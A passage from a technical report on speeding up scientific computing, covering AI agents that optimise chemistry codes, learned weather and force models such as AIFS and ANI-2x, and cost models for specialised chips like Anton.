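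The researchers expect better exponents, and the result may have indirect value for programmers. Theorists had shown that many other problems could be converted into the shortest-paths problem or were at least as hard, including a method of comparing trees that biologists use on RNA structures. The supposed limit on shortest paths is no longer a reason not to look for much faster methods. The result also suggests that past rates of discovery may be a poor guide to how often AI will find new algorithms. Sherry and Thompson found that discovery had slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 per cent of the known algorithm families, but their data predate this kind of AI research.

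### AI systems that tune scientific code

AI has already produced much larger savings by improving existing programs. Chow and Li (2026), in *Can AI Agents Reliably Optimize Computational Chemistry Codes?*, gave OpenAI models the source code of two widely used packages, LAMMPS for molecular dynamics and PySCF for quantum chemistry. One agent proposed changes and tested them on training calculations. A separate agent ran different calculations and accepted a change only if the program became faster and stayed accurate. Chow and Li then timed the final versions on further systems, such as DNA in water.

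| Package | Calculation | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS | water, and DNA in water | 19–22% in most cases |
| LAMMPS | the same at constant pressure | none |
| PySCF | ground state of a molecule | 5–28% |
| PySCF | excited states | 84–94% |

The LAMMPS result is a speedup of about 1.25, a little more than a memory-bound code gets from one year of better chips. It came mainly from faster code for short-range forces, and the atoms followed exactly the same paths as before. Simulations at constant pressure ran no faster, probably because the agents had trained only on simulations at constant volume and energy.

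The agents made the excited-state calculations 6 to 17 times as fast by changing the algorithm. Hardware would take six to nine years to provide the same speedup at 36 per cent a year, the growth rate of arithmetic speed per AI chip. PySCF finds excited states by improving a set of guesses until they satisfy the equations, and the new version used better initial guesses and better corrections. For one molecule, the program needed 9 rounds instead of 45 and applied its main matrix 51 times instead of 771. Chow and Li had pointed the agents to papers on such methods, so some of this gain probably came from adding known ideas to a package that lacked them.

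They also report speeding up their own molecular dynamics program by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the original code was simple and ran on a single processor core. Rewriting it made it 10 to 100 times as fast even before it used more cores or a GPU. Speedups like these depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they are weak evidence of what AI could do for a mature package.

The method has other weaknesses. Repeated runs with the same model produced different results. In another experiment, an agent working directly with a researcher designed a program to choose between solvers for difficult molecules. The program took six times as long as the standard solver on an easy molecule because the agent had added an unnecessary check. Chow and Li found that less clearly defined tasks needed more guidance from scientists.

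### Gains that depend on the chip

In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues at RIKEN (2026) had 28 AI models convert 30 small numerical programs from ordinary single-core code to code for NVIDIA's B300. They used the roofline to estimate each program's maximum speed. Gemini 4 Neon's programs ran at 2.0 times that estimate on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's at 1.6 times. Kimi K3, the best model with downloadable weights, reached 0.32 times.

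A program can beat its roofline by changing something the roofline was calculated from, such as the number format or the amount of data moved. Zhang and colleagues counted 103 solutions that did so without changing the basic algorithm. In 66 of them, the model had moved work to narrower number formats, usually with extra steps to recover the lost accuracy. The other 37 used temporal blocking, in which a program loads a small part of the grid into fast on-chip memory and advances it several time steps before writing it back. This reduces traffic to main memory, which limits the speed of most weather and fluid codes.

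These are short test programs, and a full weather model would be much harder to restructure. Checking the results also takes effort. Of the 840 attempts, 28 passed the automatic tests but failed when another AI agent searched for bugs.

Like FP64 emulation, the 66 solutions with narrower formats save time only on chips whose low-precision units are much faster than their ordinary ones. On very large machines, multigrid's coarsest grids have too few points to keep all the chips busy.

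### Why average rates are a poor guide

Grace found fairly smooth progress from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson found large but infrequent jumps. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Grace mostly tracked the performance of whole programs, which improve through many small changes as well as new ideas. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in the growth rate. They found an average of 1.44 such changes per family after the first algorithm, over a history that often spans decades.

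For a group planning its budget, the jumps are the harder part to forecast. Someone who projected the 1947–50 rate of progress on Poisson's equation would have been badly wrong about the next twenty years. The survey's median rates are hardly more useful for planning, because many families barely improve and a few improve enormously.

The state of a group's own code is more informative. If its solver already does a small, fixed number of operations per grid point, as multigrid does, a new method for the same equations can reduce only that number. There may be far more room for improvement if the solver's work grows much faster than the number of grid points, or if it takes hundreds of iterations where a published method takes a few dozen.

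## The case for replacing solvers with learned models

Even where no better numerical method is left to find, a learned model can use less computation than a solver because it estimates the output instead of solving the equations. Researchers train it on examples of inputs and correct outputs so that it can make these estimates for new inputs.

Learned models can take over three kinds of work. In weather forecasting they replace the whole simulation. Elsewhere they replace one routine inside a solver, such as its treatment of clouds, and Amdahl's law limits the speedup because the rest of the solver runs no faster. In chemistry they mostly replace the slow quantum calculation of the forces on the atoms, while an ordinary molecular dynamics program still moves the atoms.

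### How a learned weather model works

Weather forecasting is the strongest case for replacing a whole simulation. Much of the best evidence comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a conventional model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a learned one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), side by side from the same starting conditions. ECMWF put AIFS into daily use in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). In July it added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is.

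AIFS learned mainly from a reanalysis called ERA5, using data for 1979 to 2022. Instruments never measure the whole atmosphere at once, so ECMWF produced ERA5 by running a conventional model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. This gave an estimate of the complete state of the atmosphere at regular intervals.

Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe two stages of training for the single-forecast version:

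1. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error. It does this 260,000 times, with 16 examples each time.
2. The program then feeds the network's predictions back in as inputs, so that the network learns to cope with its own errors. These chains grow from one step to 12, which covers three days. This stage takes about 7,900 more rounds and uses the estimates of the atmosphere that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts.

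A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these six-hour steps. The conventional global model with 10 km cells described earlier advances 75 seconds at a time, so it takes 288 steps to cover six hours. AIFS also has a coarser grid, with points about 28 km apart, and does much of its computation on an internal grid of only 40,320 points.

A learned model can be more accurate than the solver it replaces. AIFS is trained to predict ECMWF's reconstruction of what the atmosphere did next, rather than the IFS's forecasts, so errors that build up in a long IFS forecast don't necessarily carry over.

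### Speed, energy and training cost

AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single A100 GPU. *AI/ML from NWP to atmospheric composition forecasting* (Rouil, 2026) compares a learned forecast that takes two minutes with a conventional one that takes an hour on a supercomputer.

ECMWF also says AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Measurements that could confirm such figures are rare. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) found no published measurement of energy per forecast for any of the six weather systems it assessed.

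Figures from Hadade (2025), *Scaling IFS to 1 km and beyond*, allow a rough check of ECMWF's claim. The IFS with 9 km cells simulates between 333 and 738 days per megawatt-hour, depending on the machine and the number of nodes, so a ten-day run takes 14 to 30 kilowatt-hours. An A100 GPU that draws 400 watts for two and a half minutes uses 0.017 kilowatt-hours. The IFS run therefore uses 800 to 1,800 times as much energy, which agrees with ECMWF's claim, though this estimate ignores the rest of the server that holds the GPU.

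Much of that saving comes from AIFS's coarser grid. If work grows as the cube of the resolution, a conventional forecast with 28 km cells would use about a thirtieth of the energy of one with 9 km cells, and AIFS would reduce that by a factor of only about 25 to 60. But the coarser conventional forecast would be less accurate than the 9 km version, which AIFS already beats on most large-scale measures. The factor of 1,000 is therefore the fairer comparison for someone who needs only those measures, though AIFS can't replace the conventional forecast for someone who needs detail finer than 28 km.

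Training a model takes far more energy than running a forecast, and the amount varies enormously between models. Colfescu and colleagues estimated the energy for the first three models in this table from published training times. The estimate in the last row assumes that each chip draws a kilowatt and uses the training time from ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), which describes the ensemble version in use since May 2026.

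| Model | Training | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model (2022) | 5.5 days on one A100 | 37 |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | 4 weeks on 32 Google TPUs | 2,900 |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 4 networks, each 16 days on 192 V100s | 62,000 |
| AIFS ensemble, version 2 | about a week on 32 GH200s | about 5,400 |

Keisler's model, an early one, was the cheapest of these to train. Rouil describes it as competitive with the American global model, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather match or beat the IFS on standard measures. The table covers only the final training runs, not failed experiments or the production of ERA5.

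### Accuracy on ordinary weather

Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in the northern hemisphere in 2023, so a seven-day AIFS forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for six to six and a half days. According to Rouil, a seven-day forecast in 2020 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2000. At that rate, AIFS's lead equals five to ten years of progress in conventional forecasting.

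The first learned weather models were trained to minimise mean squared error, which made their forecasts blurrier as the outlook became less certain. Suppose a town has an even chance of 0 or 40 millimetres of rain, depending on a storm's path. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 millimetres, even though that amount won't fall. AIFS was better than the IFS at predicting 1 to 10 millimetres of rain but worse at predicting heavier rain, which it forecast too rarely.

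The ensemble version avoids most of the blurring by using a different measure of error, the continuous ranked probability score. During training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from different random noise, and the program compares them with the outcome, y. In its basic form the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

and lower is better. The first term penalises errors, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other. In the example, two forecasts of 20 millimetres always score 20. Two forecasts that each pick 0 or 40 at random score 10 on average, so training favours distinct, realistic outcomes over a blur.

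Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the learned ensemble beat the IFS ensemble by up to 25 per cent on conditions above the surface. It was better for temperature near the ground and for rain in the first half of the forecast, but worse for wind near the ground and for temperature at about 16 km, the highest level compared. The second version adds ocean waves, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave height errors are about 10 per cent lower than those of the IFS.

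A neural network's output need not obey physical laws. An early version of AIFS predicted negative rainfall in some places, and in others more rain from convective clouds than from all clouds together. The developers added a final layer that sets negative amounts to zero and defines convective rain as a fraction of the total. This also made the rain forecasts more accurate, but the layer doesn't make the model conserve mass or energy.

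### Record heat, hurricanes and small storms

The usual objection to learned forecasts is that they may handle extreme weather poorly, because the past weather they are trained on includes few extremes and nothing beyond existing records. A 2026 global study by Zhongwei Zhang and others found that learned models underestimated record-breaking heat and wind, and did worse than conventional models.

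Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair because it compared learned models that predict an average of the possible outcomes with single conventional runs, which each follow one possible outcome and so can reach extreme values. They compared ensembles instead, using two learned models from Google DeepMind and all land areas in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, the better of the learned models.

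WeatherNext 2 also gave better probabilities. Three days ahead, its Brier score for records, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 24 per cent better than the IFS's. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble's Brier score by 14 per cent and left it missing only 9 to 16 per cent of records entirely. Learned ensembles therefore seem to have a real but smaller advantage over a well-corrected conventional one. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't settle the question for wind or rain.

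Hurricane forecasts are also evidence against the view that learned models are generally weak at predicting extremes. The US National Hurricane Center's results for the 2025 Atlantic season, reproduced in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), show that Google DeepMind's model predicted hurricane intensity best at most forecast lengths. It beat the centre's official forecast, while the American and European global models came last.

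Extreme rain is harder for learned models to predict. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. ECMWF's conventional and learned ensembles both warned of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and Lang and Magnusson found that the learned one, AIFS, underestimated it more. They give its coarser grid as a likely reason.

A grid with points 28 km apart can't represent an individual thunderstorm. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) therefore tests global models only on whether they predict the right region for severe storms. For forecasts several days ahead, most learned models didn't beat ECMWF's conventional forecast on this test, but the differences were small.

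Learned models with finer grids exist for single regions. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has trained HRRRCast, a learned counterpart to its conventional storm model, HRRR, on the same 3 km grid. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared both models with seven months of observations. The average of HRRRCast's ensemble predicted rain and radar echoes better than HRRR in most cases. Comparing single forecasts is fairer, since HRRR makes only one. A single HRRRCast forecast was better than HRRR's for weak radar echoes, about equal for moderate ones and slightly worse for the most intense storms. HRRRCast was generally better at predicting where storms would be than at reproducing their structure.

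Forecasters can use learned and conventional models together, at different scales. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a system that nudges the IFS, a conventional model, toward forecasts from AIFS, a learned model, but only for weather patterns larger than about 1,900 km. The IFS alone computes smaller patterns. Such a hybrid loses the energy savings of a learned model, because the conventional model still has to run.

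### What still comes from conventional systems

Every AIFS forecast starts from a state of the atmosphere that ECMWF's conventional system calculates by combining a short IFS forecast with about 60 million observations. The training data also come from conventional systems, and ECMWF says it used no observations directly to train the second version of the ensemble. HRRRCast also needs a conventional American forecast for the weather entering its region. Some newer models forecast directly from observations, but most still depend on a conventional system for their starting point.

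The dependence causes practical problems. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which changed how the starting states represent sea ice and the ocean surface. In tests before the upgrade, the existing AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature were up to 20 per cent larger when it started from the new states. The developers had to retrain it with only five months of prototype data. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Arctic temperature errors were still 30 per cent larger than before when measured against the new IFS states. The learned ensemble still generally beat the IFS there when measured against observations.

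A weather centre therefore still needs its conventional system to run its learned one. The thousandfold saving applies only to the forecast, not to preparing the starting state. A national weather service that downloads both the model and the starting state for free saves much more, because ECMWF pays to produce them.

Climate projection is harder for learned models than weather forecasting. The weather in a ten-day forecast usually resembles something in the past 40 years, but a projection for 2080 has to cover conditions outside the training record, including slow changes in oceans and ice. Colfescu and colleagues say that progress has been slower for climate than for weather.

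### Force models and the ladder of cost

According to *Can AI improve the current state of molecular simulation?*, a post introducing a podcast, chemists have long had to choose between fast simulations that give wrong answers and accurate ones that are too slow to be useful. The fast simulations use classical force fields, which are fixed formulas with parameters fitted to experiments and quantum calculations. These formulas are less reliable for unusual molecules and for chemical reactions. The accurate simulations compute the electrons' behaviour at every time step.

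A learned force model falls between them. ANI-2x, an established example for organic molecules, learned from millions of density functional calculations on small molecules. It computes forces in three steps:

1. It describes the surroundings of each atom with 1,008 numbers, which it computes from the distances and angles to neighbours within about 5 ångströms.
2. A small network for that chemical element turns the numbers into an energy, and the program adds up the energies of all the atoms to get a total, E.
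3. The program differentiates the total with respect to each atom's position, rᵢ, to get the force on that atom:

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

A learned force model calculates the forces on each atom from its neighbours alone, so the work grows in proportion to the number of atoms. However, anything more than about 5 ångströms away has no direct effect on the atom. Unlike a learned weather model, a learned force model can't be expected to be more accurate than the method that supplied its training data. At best it reproduces that quantum method's results, including the errors.

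The table shows the ladder from cheapest to most expensive. The growth rates are for standard versions of each method.

| Method | Source of the forces | Extra work for ten times as many atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Classical force field | fixed formulas | about 10-fold |
| Learned force model | network trained on quantum results | about 10-fold |
| Density functional theory | approximate calculation of the electrons | about 1,000-fold |
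| Coupled cluster | more accurate calculation of the electrons | about 1,000,000-fold |

De Alwis, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads*, compared only the speed of classical and learned force fields. They simulated chains of up to 1,000 units of alanine, a simple amino acid, because such chains resemble the molecules in the training data and can have any length. In the simulations with a learned force field, ANI-2x computed the forces within the chain, and a classical force field handled the surrounding water.

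On an A100, simulating systems of 2,000 to 35,000 atoms partly with a learned model took 100 to 230 times as long as using a classical force field for every atom. For systems of 145,000 to 600,000 atoms, the factor fell to between 15 and 75, because most of the added atoms are water. The longest chain has about 10,000 atoms, less than 2 per cent of the largest system, yet the learned model took most of the running time.

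Whether a learned force model saves money therefore depends on which method it replaces. A group that now uses a classical force field would get better accuracy but need 15 to 230 times as much computing time. A group that would otherwise run density functional theory at every step would save a great deal of computing time, and the saving grows with the size of the molecule. With ten times as many atoms, density functional theory takes 1,000 times as much work and the learned model takes ten times as much, so the learned model's advantage becomes 100 times larger.

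Simulations with learned models also still fall far short of biological timescales. The large copper simulation mentioned earlier, which used a learned force model, covered 149 nanoseconds a day. Anton 3 covers over a thousand times as much per day, but with a classical force field and a much smaller system.

### Why force models use GPUs poorly

For a small test molecule, ANI-2x needs about 10 million operations, roughly 1,250 times as many as the 8,000 or so that a classical force field needs. The measured slowdown is smaller than this because the networks' matrix multiplications run efficiently in parallel. De Alwis and colleagues found several reasons why the rest of the calculation doesn't.

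The program spends time starting separate tasks on the GPU, up to 96 for the force calculation alone. If nothing overlapped, starting them could take 0.2 to 1 millisecond per step, which is about as long as GROMACS needs for a whole classical step at its fastest, or longer. Memory access also slows the calculation. Atoms move, so each one's list of neighbours keeps changing, and the GPU has to fetch scattered data that it rarely uses twice. Differentiating the energy makes this worse because the program has to go back through every stage and retrieve the intermediate results.

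The second model in the study, TorchMD-Net, spent 45 to 70 per cent of its time passing information between neighbouring atoms. Neither model could run a single simulation across several GPUs, because the simulation packages didn't yet support this for learned forces.

Better software removes some of this overhead. To describe the atoms' surroundings, the NNPOps library combines about 60 tasks into four, which makes that stage nearly 100 times as fast and the whole force calculation 17 to 20 times as fast. The gain is largest for small systems. Part of the speed gap between learned and classical force fields therefore comes from programming and could shrink without a change in hardware.

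### Pay once, use many times

Advocates of learned models make an argument that applies beyond weather and chemistry. A conventional solver does the full calculation for every new case, whereas a learned model does much of the work once, in training, and then needs little compute for each use. After one week of training, ECMWF's learned ensemble makes 51 15-day forecasts four times a day, or about 74,000 a year. Copying a trained model also costs almost nothing. ECMWF publishes its model under a licence that lets anyone use it, so others can benefit without sharing the training cost.

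Learned models also benefit from hardware progress, because they rely on matrix multiplication, often in low precision, which chip designers have sped up most. Colfescu and colleagues cite the climate scientist Balaji, who argues that machine learning offers a way to reduce the computation climate models need, now that chips are improving more slowly.

Their results show why that appeals to climate scientists. Across several generations of climate models, error fell by 13.5 per cent for each doubling of computing, a figure that includes the benefit of better science. At this rate, halving the error again would take about 28 times as much computing.

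The hardware argument holds better for some learned models than for others. AIFS trains in mixed precision and consists largely of big matrix operations. In the poly-alanine study, the main matrix routines in TorchMD-Net used 32-bit numbers, so they gained nothing from faster 16-bit units. At almost every system size, ANI-2x computed forces faster on a V100, from 2017, than on the A100 that replaced it in 2020. The researchers attribute this to the many short tasks, which left the A100's extra capacity idle. The H100 was faster than both.

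The argument about reuse depends on how long a trained model stays useful and how many people run it. Published estimates for weather are favourable. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimate that learned models need 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a conventional one over a year of use, including the energy for training (*Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*). They limit their conclusion to low-resolution forecasts.

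## Whether a specialised chip repays its development cost

Like a trained model, a chip designed for one calculation costs the buyer a large sum once and then saves money on every run. It also competes with general chips that improve every year, while its own speed stays the same. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a buyer must need before a specialised design repays its development cost. Their formula is a good starting point, but it implies that some chips stay in service for decades, and it can't account for the decision to build Anton.

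### Thompson and Spanuth's formula

For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could get several general chips and use them one after another, each faster than the last. The specialised chip pays if it does more work than the whole series. The formula uses these symbols:

- S is the specialised chip's speed divided by that of a general chip bought on the same day;
- g is the yearly growth in the speed that a dollar buys in general chips;
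- m is the number of years a buyer keeps each general chip;
- F is the cost of developing the specialised chip;
- N is the number of specialised chips made;
- k is the cost of making one chip of either kind;
- T is the number of years the series of general chips lasts.

If a general chip starts with a speed of 1, the specialised chip does S × T units of work in T years. The general chips' speed grows as (1 + g)ᵗ, and adding up their work over T years gives ((1 + g)ᵀ − 1)/ln(1 + g). The two amounts are equal when

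$$S = \frac{(1+g)^T - 1}{T \ln(1+g)}$$

T depends on the prices. Thompson and Spanuth found that Intel's fixed costs, for research and factories, were about as large as its cost of making the chips, so they set the full cost of a general chip at 2k. A specialised chip costs k plus its share of the development cost, F/N. If both sellers add the same percentage markup, the markup cancels out, and

$$T = m \times \frac{k + F/N}{2k} = \frac{m}{2}\left(1 + \frac{F}{kN}\right)$$

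They put F at 30 million dollars for a chip made with an older manufacturing process. The newest process cost about 80 million dollars in 2018. They set k at 50 dollars, Intel's production spending in 2015 divided by the number of processors it sold. They set m at four years.

Suppose a buyer needs 27,000 chips. Development adds 1,111 dollars to the cost of each specialised chip, bringing it to 1,161 dollars, while a general chip costs 100. For the price of one specialised chip, the buyer could get 11.6 general chips, which would last 46 years if used one after another for four years each. If general chips get 8 per cent faster each year, the specialised chip has to be about ten times as fast as today's general chip to match them over that period.

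The next table gives the paper's thresholds for the growth rates of 2000–04 and 2008–13. The values of T follow from the formula.

| Speedup | Chips needed at 48% a year | T (years) | Chips needed at 8% a year | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold speedup realistic because Google's first TPU, a chip for neural networks, achieved about that across a range of applications. For a chip with that speedup, the slowdown in general hardware progress cut the threshold to about a sixth of its earlier level.

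The thresholds are sensitive to the inputs. Intel's chief executive, the paper's source for m, said in 2016 that people had begun to keep their computers for five or six years. Setting m to six raises the threshold of 27,000 to 41,000, because general chips that last longer are cheaper to use.

### Limiting the chip's service life

No laboratory will run a chip for 46 years. Thompson and Spanuth don't limit its service life, so the calculation that follows is an addition to their model. Let the specialised chip run for L years. The same money still buys enough general chips to last T years in a row, but the buyer can run them side by side instead, as T/L parallel series that each last L years. The required speedup becomes

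$$S = \frac{T}{L} \times \frac{(1+g)^L - 1}{L \ln(1+g)}$$

For 27,000 chips and a service life of five years, T/L is 9.3. General chips that improve by 8 per cent a year are on average 1.22 times as fast over the five years as at the start. The specialised chip therefore has to be 9.3 × 1.22, or about 11, times as fast. That is close to the paper's answer of ten, but at faster growth rates the limit makes a larger difference:

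| Speedup | Chips needed at 48% a year, five-year life | Chips needed at 8% a year, five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,600 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 85,000 | 31,000 |
| 2 | 990,000 | 194,000 |

If general chips improve by 48 per cent a year, this limit halves the threshold for a tenfold speedup, because the comparison no longer includes the general chips bought in the sixth to ninth years, which are by far the fastest. With the limit in place, slowing the improvement to 8 per cent a year cuts the threshold to a little over a third of its value at 48 per cent, compared with a sixth in the paper. Slower general progress still helps specialised chips, but less than Thompson and Spanuth suggest.

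Their model also puts specialised chips at a disadvantage by assuming that the general chips improve continuously, on the grounds that large users replace some of their computers all the time. If the buyer instead replaces every chip at once every four years, the specialised chip in the 167,000-chip case needs to be only about 5.5 times as fast.

### How many years a lead lasts

A simpler question is how long general chips take to catch up. A lead of S lasts ln(S)/ln(1 + g) years:

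| Lead | At 48% a year | At 29% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 years | 9 years | 30 years |
| 100 times | 12 years | 18 years | 60 years |

Google said that its first TPU gained the equivalent of seven years of Moore's law. That fits a tenfold lead if chips double in speed every two years. If speed grew by 8 per cent a year, the same lead would equal 30 years of progress, so a lead stated in years means little without the assumed growth rate.

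How long a specialised chip keeps its lead depends on how fast its competitor improves. The speed per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by about 49 per cent a year, so a hundredfold lead over GPUs in low-precision arithmetic would last about 12 years. A hundredfold lead over a memory-bound code that gains 19 per cent a year from new chips would last 26 years.

A specialised chip loses some of its speed advantage over general chips before it is ready. *Defying Moore*, an article about chips made with older processes, gives 18 months as a typical time from the first detailed description of the circuits to a working chip. In that time, general chips become 1.8 times as fast if their speed grows by 48 per cent a year, but only 1.12 times as fast if it grows by 8 per cent.

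Converting a specialised chip's lead into years of general hardware progress also assumes that general chips are improving at the same task. Anton leads in time steps per second on a single simulation, and general chips have barely improved on that measure since 2010, so figures for arithmetic speed per dollar can't be used to convert its lead into years.

### Why Anton was worth building

Anton is the clearest case against using these thresholds as a general rule. Anton 1 had 512 chips, so with the paper's inputs, development would cost 58,600 dollars per chip, and the money for one chip would buy a 2,300-year supply of general chips. At 8 per cent growth, the original formula then requires a speedup with 77 digits. The five-year version requires a more sensible speedup of about 570, but an Anton 1 chip was only 17.6 times as fast as a Xeon core. Even if the laboratory had built ten machines,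 the required speedup would have been 58.

D. E. Shaw Research built Anton 1 anyway, because it wanted to finish single long simulations sooner, and the formulas don't account for that. They add up total work, so ten chips running side by side count the same as one chip ten times as fast. But the steps of a single simulation have to run one after another, so only the faster chip finishes it sooner. At benchmark speeds, Anton 1 took two months to simulate a millisecond. The fastest earlier cluster would have needed almost six years, and adding more clusters would not have shortened that.

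Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge in a footnote that some problems would take so long on general hardware that people either run them on specialised chips or don't run them at all. For those problems, the buyer has to decide what the result is worth. Running continuously for five years, Anton 1 could simulate about 30 milliseconds of protein motion. If we assume it cost 30 million dollars to develop, which is the paper's value for F, each simulated millisecond cost about a million dollars, plus the cost of building and running the machine. A wealthy founder who wanted to see proteins move on that timescale could reasonably pay that, though few public funding agencies would.

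The exception covers only calculations that consist of a long chain of steps, and only while nobody sells a chip that can run them as fast. Cerebras's wafer already matches Anton 3's step rate for some metals. If it could do the same for proteins, anyone developing a new Anton would have to justify its cost against a machine already on sale.

Most scientific computing falls outside the exception, so the thresholds are a real obstacle. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of climate modelling. Earlier work had suggested that specialised hardware could run more detailed climate models, but there are too few climate researchers to pay for it, and they mostly use commercial chips.

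### What a chip costs to develop now

The most quoted recent figure, 725 million dollars, is far above 30 million. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports this estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) for a fairly large chip made with a 2-nanometre process. About 314 million dollars of that is for software and 154 million for verification, or checking the design for errors before production. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives the same total and traces it, through a Taiwanese newspaper, to unnamed sources in the supply chain. Since the numbers match exactly, they probably come from a single estimate.

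That estimate may be much too high. Semiconductor Engineering notes that in 2018 IBS estimated the development cost of a 5-nanometre chip at 542 million dollars, and argues that if this were true, only two or three such chips would be in production.

The other input that needs updating is k. Fifty dollars is still about right for a phone processor, since Tom's Hardware reports an IBS estimate that Apple's 3-nanometre chip costs about that much to make. But a laboratory's alternative to a specialised chip is usually a GPU, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A threshold stated as a number of 50-dollar chips therefore doesn't help a group decide whether to buy GPUs.

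Stating the threshold in money avoids the problem because k drops out. The specialised design pays if the general chips needed for the same work would cost more than F + kN. The next table gives this break-even bill, using the five-year formula and growth of 48 per cent a year, which is close to the recent rate for AI chips. The two cheapest designs come from a study described below.

| Design | Development cost | Break-even bill, tenfold speedup | Break-even bill, twofold speedup |
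|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning chip, 28 nm | $4.3 million | $4.9 million | $11 million |
| Deep-learning chip, 16 nm | $8.6 million | $9.8 million | $23 million |
| Thompson and Spanuth's input | $30 million | $34 million | $79 million |
| IBS estimate, 2 nm | $725 million | $830 million | $1.9 billion |

A specialised chip with a tenfold speedup repays its design cost if the group would otherwise have spent slightly more than that cost on general chips. At an assumed 30,000 dollars per GPU, the 34 million dollars in the third row would buy about 1,100 GPUs, and the 830 million in the last row would buy about 28,000.

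The large AI companies can easily pass even the highest of these thresholds. Axios's *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI has joined Google, Amazon and Microsoft in designing its own chips, and that Anthropic is looking into doing the same. OpenAI's chip runs trained models but isn't designed for training new ones, so the company still needs chips from NVIDIA and others.

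### Older manufacturing processes

A scientific group does not need to use the newest manufacturing process. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added up the cost of developing chips for four applications on processes from 250 to 16 nanometres. They counted wages, design software, licences for ready-made circuits, packaging, and masks (the patterned plates a factory uses to print a chip). The table below gives their results for a deep-learning chip. The last column is the lifetime cost of the whole server, including electricity, for each trillion operations per second.

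| Process | Masks | Total development cost | Lifetime cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $3.3 million | $100 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $4.3 million | $44 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $8.6 million | $18 |

The totals are much lower than Thompson and Spanuth's figure of 30 million dollars, partly because each chip repeats one small unit many times, so there is less to design. The prices date from 2016, and a chip with as many different parts as Anton's would cost more.

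Under Khazraee and colleagues' "two-for-two" rule of thumb, a specialised chip at least breaks even if the existing computing bill is more than twice the development cost and the new chip at least halves the cost per operation. Development then costs less than half of the existing bill, and running the new chips costs at most half. The rule leaves out improvement in general chips, so it favours specialised chips too much when general chips are improving quickly.

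A newer manufacturing process often isn't worth its extra cost. For the same work, the GPU in their comparison, an NVIDIA K20X, cost 17,580 dollars per trillion operations a second, about 400 times as much as the 28-nanometre chip. Moving to 16 nanometres would save another 26 dollars per trillion operations a second but add 4.3 million dollars to the development cost. At those figures, the move pays off only if the work would have cost about 2.9 billion dollars on GPUs. The K20X dates from 2012, and few scientific chips could achieve a 400-fold advantage. With a tenfold advantage, the move would pay off if the work would have cost more than about 72 million dollars on GPUs, which is still more than most groups spend.

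*Defying Moore* makes the same argument for more recent processes. It estimates that moving a typical deep-learning chip from 12 to 3 nanometres would speed it up by at most 2.9 times, rather than the eight times suggested by the usual reading of Moore's law. A 12-nanometre design called Galileo, which exists only as a computer model, trained neural networks 2.2 times as fast as NVIDIA's 7-nanometre A100 and 1.1 times as fast as the newer H100.

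The 2.9-fold limit comes from a version of Amdahl's law. Smaller transistors greatly speed up arithmetic but don't shorten the time a program spends waiting for memory, since designers can attach equally fast memory to an older chip. By the same formula, a grid code that spends 80 per cent of its time limited by memory bandwidth would run at most 1.25 times as fast on the newer process. A weather group that designed its own chip could therefore use an old process with little loss of speed. However, specialised arithmetic units would also speed up its code only slightly, so it would struggle to reach the tenfold speedup.

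### Moving the software

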